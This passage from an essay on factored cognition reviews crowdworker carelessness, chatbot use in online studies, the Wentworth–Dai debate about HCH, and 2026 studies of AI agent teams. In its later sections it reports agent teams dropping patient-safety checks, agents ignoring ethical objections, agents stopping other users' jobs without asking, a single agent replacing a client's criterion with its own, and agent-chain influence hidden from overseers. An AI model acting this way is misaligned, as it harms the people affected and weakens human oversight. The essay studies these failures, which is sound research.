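| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Explaining the purpose led people to do more work, but the improvement in precision wasn't statistically significant. Telling people their work was useless lowered precision by about seven percentage points when every image counts equally. The gap in the table is smaller because the table averages over workers rather than images, which suggests that much of the carelessness came from people who labelled many images.

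Leaving out the purpose was therefore less harmful than telling people their work had none. Some workers supplied their own purpose. One who got no explanation assumed the objects were cells and found that "kind of interesting". In a factored cognition experiment, a participant who guesses at the purpose may also start answering the larger question they think the step serves.

Experimenters can often explain why the research matters without revealing anything about the tree. Chandler and Kapelner told workers the purpose of the whole project but not what a particular image would be used to decide. Ought could tell a judge that the ratings would help test a way of supervising AI systems, without revealing the film review or the other steps.

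It's harder to convince participants that their own answer matters. A judge who knows that seven other people are rating the same step may suspect that their rating won't change the result. Someone who answers a subquestion may never find out whether anybody used the answer. Ensembling, which combines several ratings of the same step, corrects for judges' mistakes, but it could also make each judge less careful if they feel that their work is being thrown away. Nobody appears to have tested this in a factored cognition experiment.

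Chandler and Kapelner also found that precision was 14 percentage points lower after more than ten images than at the start. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could the pay, which fell from ten cents for the first image to two cents from the ninth onwards, or 24 cents an hour at the average pace of five minutes an image. The researchers suspected that the people who labelled the most images were those who worked too fast or carelessly. Hata and colleagues followed the same workers over time at steady pay and found no such drop, so tiredness alone probably doesn't explain it.

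### How to tell that someone has stopped paying attention

Time is the easiest thing to measure. A judge who rates 70 words of subclaims after two seconds can't have read them, so a minimum time catches the worst cases. Beyond that, time is a poor guide to how carefully someone worked. Someone who leaves the page open while doing something else can appear to have spent five minutes thinking. In the reading experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges who took longer weren't more accurate. A fast worker may be good at the job, like the long-term workers who got faster while their accuracy stayed the same.

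Cheng and colleagues excluded anyone who left the browser window for more than ten seconds. This detects a participant reading the news in another tab, but not one looking at a phone. It could also exclude a conscientious person looking up a word.

Attention checks are questions with an obvious answer, such as an instruction to select "disagree". They identify people who don't read at all, but often miss those whose attention comes and goes. Suppose a judge's attention lapses 20% of the time, and during a lapse the judge picks one of two answers at random. The judge will fail 10% of checks on average, and will pass two checks 81% of the time. Harder checks can wrongly flag attentive judges, since many of them will also overlook a missing piece of evidence in a claim the experimenter has planted.

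Another method is to show participants the same item twice and see whether they answer consistently. This can miss a judge who enters 70% for everything and wrongly flag a careful one who is torn between 40% and 60%. In a claim tree, the judge may also remember the first rating, in which case the second one measures memory.

Dropout seems a clearer sign of boredom, but people also leave for other reasons. In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, a quarter of workers left before finishing one image, many of them perhaps because they first had to watch a three-minute video and pass a quiz without pay. Sixteen people stopped after 32 images, when they had earned exactly one dollar, apparently because they had set themselves that target.

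Dropout also distorts the other measures. Suppose half of 100 participants are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 75%. If 30 of the weaker ones leave, the average rises to 81% even though no one has become more accurate.

A few careless answers can badly distort a result that depends on rare responses. In 2020, an online survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggested that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. Attempts to replicate it found serious problems with data quality, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Ought's best rule for claim trees is similarly vulnerable, because one very low rating is enough to reject a claim, and a judge who clicks at random will sometimes give one.

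### Handing the work to a chatbot

Since late 2022, workers who don't want to write something have been able to ask ChatGPT to do it. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar for each medical abstract they summarised in about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The researchers trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people wrote before it existed, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. Keystroke records supported this estimate, as the program classified all five summaries without pasted text as human.

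Forty-six summaries is a small sample, and summarizing is a task that chatbots do well and people find tedious. But a larger experiment on Prolific a month later gave a similar result, with estimated chatbot use of 33% to 35% among 168 workers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to discourage the practice among 720 more workers. Estimated use was 28% with no countermeasure, 24% when workers were asked directly not to use a language model, and 16% when that request was combined with a ban on copying and pasting. Asking people to write "in your own words" made little difference.

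Of 31 workers whose behaviour showed that they had used ChatGPT, for instance because they had pasted in parts of its web page, only 11 admitted it.

Later estimates vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in the summer of 2025 and found signs of language models in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval ratings above 98%, so requiring a good record on the platform did not prevent the problem. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) reports that about 9% of 928 Prolific participants submitted text they couldn't have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes another Prolific study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted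 something, although people also do that for innocent reasons.

The best measurement so far comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which used workers' chat histories rather than guessing from the text. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the times of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in only 1% of submissions, and the rate didn't rise over those three years.

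This is compatible with surveys in which many workers admit to using chatbots. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third said they had used one for some of their survey work. In the matched records, 68% of workers had used a chatbot at least once, but most did so rarely. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, or more than 200 each, while everybody else averaged about seven.

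The true rate among these workers could be higher, because three-quarters of them also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers didn't have. The rate among Prolific workers in general could be lower, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. The records don't cover Mechanical Turk.

Workers ask chatbots for help for reasons other than boredom. Those who did more studies a day were no more likely to use ChatGPT, which suggests that fatigue wasn't the main cause. Workers used it more often in longer and better-paid studies. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT, so many seem to have asked about a particular question and done the rest themselves. Some may have been stuck and wanted to give a good answer.

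Software agents that complete surveys alone are a separate problem from people who get help from a model, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that researchers often confuse the two. A 2026 study funded by Prolific, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for such agents and flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The thirteenth was apparently Mechanical Turk, since it is the only exception that Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, mentions in an open letter. Prolific has a commercial interest in this result, and two of the five people who wrote *Reply to Westwood* have worked for or advised the company.

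### Countermeasures that miss a judge's rating

Chatbots easily pass ordinary attention checks, so researchers now look at how workers produce their answers instead. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and telling participants explicitly whether they may use AI. When they asked Prolific participants not to use it, they found no signs of language models, though the group had only 50 people. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data. It also removes the best evidence of chatbot use, which is pasted text, since a worker who retypes a chatbot's answer looks much like one writing their own.

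Prolific offers researchers, at no extra cost, a detector that checks for 15 kinds of behaviour, such as switching tabs. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* gives the detector's precision as 98.7%, which means that almost everyone it flags used AI, but precision doesn't measure how many AI users it misses. The detector works only for free-text questions, whereas 53% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included help with a choice, a rating or another fixed-form answer.

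A judge in a claim tree enters a percentage, and a judge in a debate picks a side. Either can ask a chatbot and type the answer with one or two keystrokes. Ought's judges also had to explain each rating, which would provide some text to check for chatbot use. But the same requirement might tempt more people to use a chatbot, because writing explanations is tedious and is the kind of task chatbots do most easily.

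Workers currently risk little by using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 cases in which a worker used AI although the study had clearly prohibited it, and the researchers had decided whether to pay. The researchers paid in all 60. In *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) are testing whether technical barriers, moral appeals and penalties work better. Their trial has about 3,000 participants and is due to run until the end of December.

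### Whose reasoning does the experiment record?

Ought's early participants had no chatbot capable of doing their work, so the reasoning in those experiments came from people. Anyone who repeats the experiments online now first has to establish that participants are doing the reasoning themselves.

Veselovsky and colleagues took their medical summarization task from an earlier study of how information gets lost when people pass a text along a chain, each shortening the previous person's version. Summaries that the detector attributed to a language model kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for human ones. If researchers repeated the chain experiment with workers who used language models, less information would probably get lost, and the researchers might overestimate how well people hand over work.

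Assisted answers can also make a protocol look better than it is. In the keystroke study of 928 people, participants who apparently outsourced their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so an experimenter who removed only the worst performers would keep the participants who outsourced.

A chatbot can also break the isolation that factored cognition depends on. A judge who pastes a claim about a film into a chatbot may get an answer based on the plot, or on the review that the protocol hides. The judge has then received outside information without looking at another step, and may not consider it contamination.

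Ensembling works less well when people consult the same chatbot, because their mistakes are no longer independent. If three judges all copy the same chatbot's answer and it is wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is also wrong 10% of the time. The summaries attributed to language models were much more alike than the human ones, scoring 45.6 against 27.1 on a measure of similarity.

If 1% of answers come from chatbots, three judges will rarely all use one. But an average claim tree had about 32 ratings at depth 2. If each rating had an independent 1% chance of coming from a chatbot, 28% of trees would contain at least one such rating, and at 9%, 95% would. If the lowest rating decides the result, that one rating could determine it. In practice a few workers account for most of the chatbot use, so fewer trees would be affected, but some of them much more heavily. A record of who rated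 what would at least let researchers remove those workers' ratings and check whether the result changes.

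## Whether well-meaning people, or models in their place, keep to the assigned step

Boredom and low pay wouldn't be a problem in HCH, an imagined tree in which a person consults copies of themselves, because every copy would want to give a good answer. In 2022, John Wentworth and Wei Dai, who both write about AI alignment, disagreed about whether a shared aim would be enough for such a tree to work.

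### An urgent message from deep in the tree

Wentworth compared HCH to an infinitely large bureaucracy. He thinks real bureaucracies go wrong even though most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help. This counts against the possible defence that HCH would avoid the office politics that ruins real bureaucracies because everyone in it is trying to help.

He imagined a participant far down the tree who ignores the assigned question and instead returns a message that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument to support it. The next reader finds the argument convincing and passes it up, as does the reader after that. None of them has to be selfish, and the writer may sincerely believe the message. But a very large tree will produce many such messages, and readers will have to choose between them. The most persuasive ones will reach the top, whether or not they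 are true.

The same thing can happen to answers that stay on the subject. Wentworth expects people to reflexively leave out evidence against their own answers, without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose one participant gives a volume for the frog's cell and adds that published figures differ by a factor of ten, while another gives only a volume. A reader who has to pick one may prefer the second answer because it is easier to use.

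Repeated rewriting alone can also make texts more convincing and less accurate. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes experiments in which people read either an original text or a version that AI models had relayed 100 times. The relayed versions seemed more polished and credible, but were less accurate and contained fewer points of view. Answers in Ought's trees were relayed far fewer times, so any such effect was probably smaller.

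### Would copies of one person do better?

Dai replied that economists explain the inefficiencies of organisations by assuming that people want different things. An employee who hopes for a promotion, for instance, has a reason to exaggerate their part in a success, which makes it harder for the company to learn who did good work. Copies of one person wouldn't compete for credit. The imagined tree also has unlimited free labour, so it could do a lot of checking. Dai doubted HCH for other reasons, but wanted to know why shared aims and free labour wouldn't be enough to fix the problems of real organisations.

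Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups with about 20 people who mostly shared an aim and weren't trying to take credit from each other, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. In his view, missing information causes at least as much of the trouble as conflicting interests do.

Someone else in the discussion described a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates had been spending hours every week negotiating what was safe to do. They then agreed that everyone could do as they liked, but had to pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They trusted each other to report their risks honestly, so they didn't need the charge to prevent cheating. It saved time because each person could see from the charge how much their plans would affect the others.

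These stories make it plausible that people with shared aims still have trouble working together, but they don't show how much trouble copies of an AI model would have. Twenty employees have different training and may use the same word differently, which makes handovers harder. Rohin Shah, who had summarised Ought's 2019 game, expected identical agents to have less office politics. He also noted that designers could work out an elaborate protocol once and use it for every copy, whereas each human employee has to learn it separately. Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but thought testing it on people should be a high priority.

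Copies of one person would also share any unwillingness to follow the protocol. Wentworth expected that a tree of his own copies would politely refuse to take part. Shah thought a group of his copies would do much better than he could alone, if they had time to learn the protocol and adapt it. Wentworth suspected that most people would expect a bureaucracy of their own copies to work better than existing bureaucracies, and that most of them would be wrong.

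Similarity between participants can even cause failures. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents with no conflicting interests had to divide their requests so that the group could complete eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when all nine agents saw the same arbitrary number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The overall share of agents making each choice was almost the same in both conditions, but agents who saw the same number tended to choose alike, so some groups crowded into one option and others into another. In a question tree, identical participants might all investigate the same promising subquestion and leave the others alone.

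### How many messages reach the top?

How serious a problem Wentworth's urgent messages are depends on how often readers pass them on. Suppose a tree has four layers of subquestions, with each question split into ten, so that the bottom layer has 10,000. If 0.1% of the participants in that layer return an off-task message, there will be ten such messages. Three readers must pass each one on before it reaches the person at the top.

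If every reader forwards half of the off-task messages they receive, an average of 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25 reach the top. If readers forward only a tenth, the average is 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01, or one message per hundred trees.

Adding a fifth layer produces ten times as many messages but also adds a reader:

| Share of messages each reader forwards | Average reaching the top, four layers | Average reaching the top, five layers |
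|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| One tenth | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One twentieth | 0.00125 | 0.000625 |

Each extra layer multiplies the average by 10*f*, where *f* is the share of off-task messages that readers forward. Wentworth's worry about size is therefore justified in a tree like this one only if *f* is above a tenth. Below a tenth, the problem shrinks as the tree grows.

An average forwarding rate can be misleading, though. Suppose readers forward nine of the ten messages 10% of the time and the tenth, an unusually persuasive one, 90% of the time. Using the average rate of 18%, the expected number of messages that reach the top would be 10 × 0.18³ = 0.06. The correct number is 9 × 0.1³ + 0.9³ = 0.74, and nearly all of it comes from the persuasive message, which is the selection Wentworth had in mind.

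The same arithmetic can also help correct warnings get through. Suppose one of the ten messages is a correct and important warning, and readers forward it 80% of the time but forward false alarms only 40% of the time. The warning has a 51% chance of reaching the top, along with an average of 0.58 of the nine false alarms. Correct warnings are a tenth of the messages at the bottom but almost half of those that reach the top. Readers who are only moderately good at telling the two apart can therefore filter quite well over several layers.

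If readers can't tell false alarms from real ones, a rule that stops the false ones also stops the real ones. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found something similar in simulated consulting firms staffed by AI agents. Some agents emailed ethical concerns about a client's request, such as a request to make more money from borrowers who often paid late fees. Agents busy with their own subtasks ignored these emails and then left the objectors out of later ones. This is the reverse of Wentworth's example, because the urgent message was worth reading but didn't spread.

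None of the experiments with human participants in earlier sections measured how often people forwarded off-task messages. Judges in the claim-tree experiment returned percentages, so they couldn't send an urgent message up the tree. Participants in the 2018 question trees could write whatever they liked, but Ought didn't report how often they forwarded any off-task messages. Researchers could measure this by planting an irrelevant but alarming answer among the replies to a participant's subquestions and checking whether the participant passes it on.

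The nearest measurements come from AI agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find messages that lead agents to adopt an idea and pass it on. Some of these messages spread steadily through long chains, and sometimes the original idea faded while agents kept passing on what was left. Agents with their own task spread the ideas less, mainly because the task distracted them. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas stopped the spread almost completely.

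The researchers had selected these messages for their ability to spread, so ordinary off-task answers would presumably spread less. The warning's effect suggests that a simple instruction can greatly change the forwarding rate, at least in models. Wentworth expected copies of himself to watch for such messages, but he was much less optimistic about most other people.

### Doing only the work in front of you

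One contributor to the online discussion of Relay suggested that the units in such a system don't have to be fully aligned with the asker's wishes, as long as they are cheap and honest. They have to be cheap because a tree needs a great many of them. An honest unit, in this sense, puts all its effort into the question it has received and sends its messages in plain English where an operator can read them.

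For example, a participant asked to multiply two by two should answer "four" because it is correct, without considering what others will do with the answer. Somebody who answers "five" because they expect it to have better consequences is not honest in this sense, even if it does. The rule also forbids Wentworth's urgent message, because its writer is trying to influence the person at the top instead of answering the question.

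If everyone followed this rule, an overseer could learn what was going on just by reading the official messages. But the contributor noted that people in real bureaucracies don't follow it by default, since they also try to strengthen their own departments and tell the boss what the boss wants to hear.

Keeping to the assigned step is also a strange thing to ask of a conscientious person. Suppose a participant has to find a date in a hospital report and notices a dangerous dosing error on the same page. Under a strict version of the rule, the participant returns the date and trusts that somebody else is checking for errors. Many people would report the error instead, and in an ordinary workplace they would be right to.

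Relay participants also helped their groups by thinking about the next person and not only their own progress. This is compatible with the rule of keeping to the assigned step if the protocol makes preparing the next turn part of that step. The designer then has to anticipate the help a considerate participant would otherwise have given unasked.

Reading the messages may not reveal outside influence, either. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), seeing a coordinated set of social media comments shifted the judgement an AI agent passed on. When later agents in the chain didn't see the comments, the shift shrank by 54% over two handovers. The agents almost never repeated the comments' claims, so an overseer would have had trouble noticing the influence.

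### Agents that stayed within their own tasks

Teams of AI agents can come closer to HCH than human teams can in one respect, because every member can be a copy of the same model with the same goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager divided it into eight parts for eight coders.

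The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to decide whether to miss the one for safety or the one for cost.

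Teams tended to give up more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group do less about a problem because others could deal with it. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. Agents in teams that discovered the problem were less likely to try to fix it. Some explained it away, left it to another agent or ignored it.

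Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference fell to four points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. They used a language model to identify the behaviours in the transcripts. The model had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

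Naming one coder as safety lead raised the team's average score by 26 points. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. Having the manager write a document about safety requirements helped less, but combining the two worked most reliably. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't reliably help, nor did having agents review each other's work.

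The evidence was weaker for a second task, a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. Single agents scored 12 points higher than teams, and accounting for the same three behaviours reduced the gap only to 10 points. A safety lead alone improved the score by less than 2 points, while a lead with a document improved it by about 9. All five models were versions of Claude, so other models may behave differently. Shen and colleagues found a large gap between single agents and teams with some Claude models, but no consistent gap with two OpenAI models.

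These results support Wentworth's view that a shared aim isn't enough, though the agents failed in a different way than he described. They mostly stayed within their assigned tasks, and failed because no one was assigned to check the whole. Shen and colleagues likewise found that agents with narrow subtasks tended to drop any requirement the manager hadn't written into the subtask.

A safety lead is hard to fit into factored cognition because the lead has to see and test the combined result, and a participant who sees only one workspace can't do that. The protocol could split the job among several people, each checking one connection between two steps, but then somebody has to notice if a connection has no checker.

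### When each agent works for a different person

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents whose users had conflicting interests. In one environment, several researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, one agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, the team achieved 30%, even though the agents could message each other.

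Some of the behaviour fits Dai's explanation. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. But many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen members, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Conflicting interests don't explain this well, since an idle agent doesn't help its own user either. Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size.

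The experiment can't show how much damage conflicting interests did, because the separate agents also had to share information that the single agent already had. To isolate the effect, researchers could add a team of separate agents all instructed to serve every user equally.

### Which human behaviours have a counterpart?

The closest match between people and models is their failure to check inherited work. The bug in Pandigital Step Numbers survived until the last of 41 participants, and reviewers in the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied tended to run existing tests and approve the result. In one case, an agent approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program itself. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also lists ignored corrections and premature agreement among the common failures of AI teams.

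Like people, models sometimes misread or disregard a step. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises a study of 150 tasks in which human annotators found 14 kinds of failure, including ignoring the assigned task or role and repeating work unnecessarily.

Models also substituted their own judgement for the client's. When Shen and colleagues asked a single agent for a plan to increase a bank's lending profits, it refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed a different plan. It replaced the client's criterion with its own, and most people would probably approve. Teams did this less often than single agents, partly because willing agents carried on without those that refused. Dividing the work made the models more obedient to the client, which isn't always desirable.

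There is no comparable evidence that models get bored, tire over a session or rush because of low pay. One model in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues did seem to drop out. In a simulated clinic where agents couldn't message each other directly, GPT-5.6 Terra agents often gave five empty replies in a row, and the software then removed them for the rest of the session. Some patients who called back got no answer. This looks like a worker losing interest, but the researchers didn't establish why the replies were empty.
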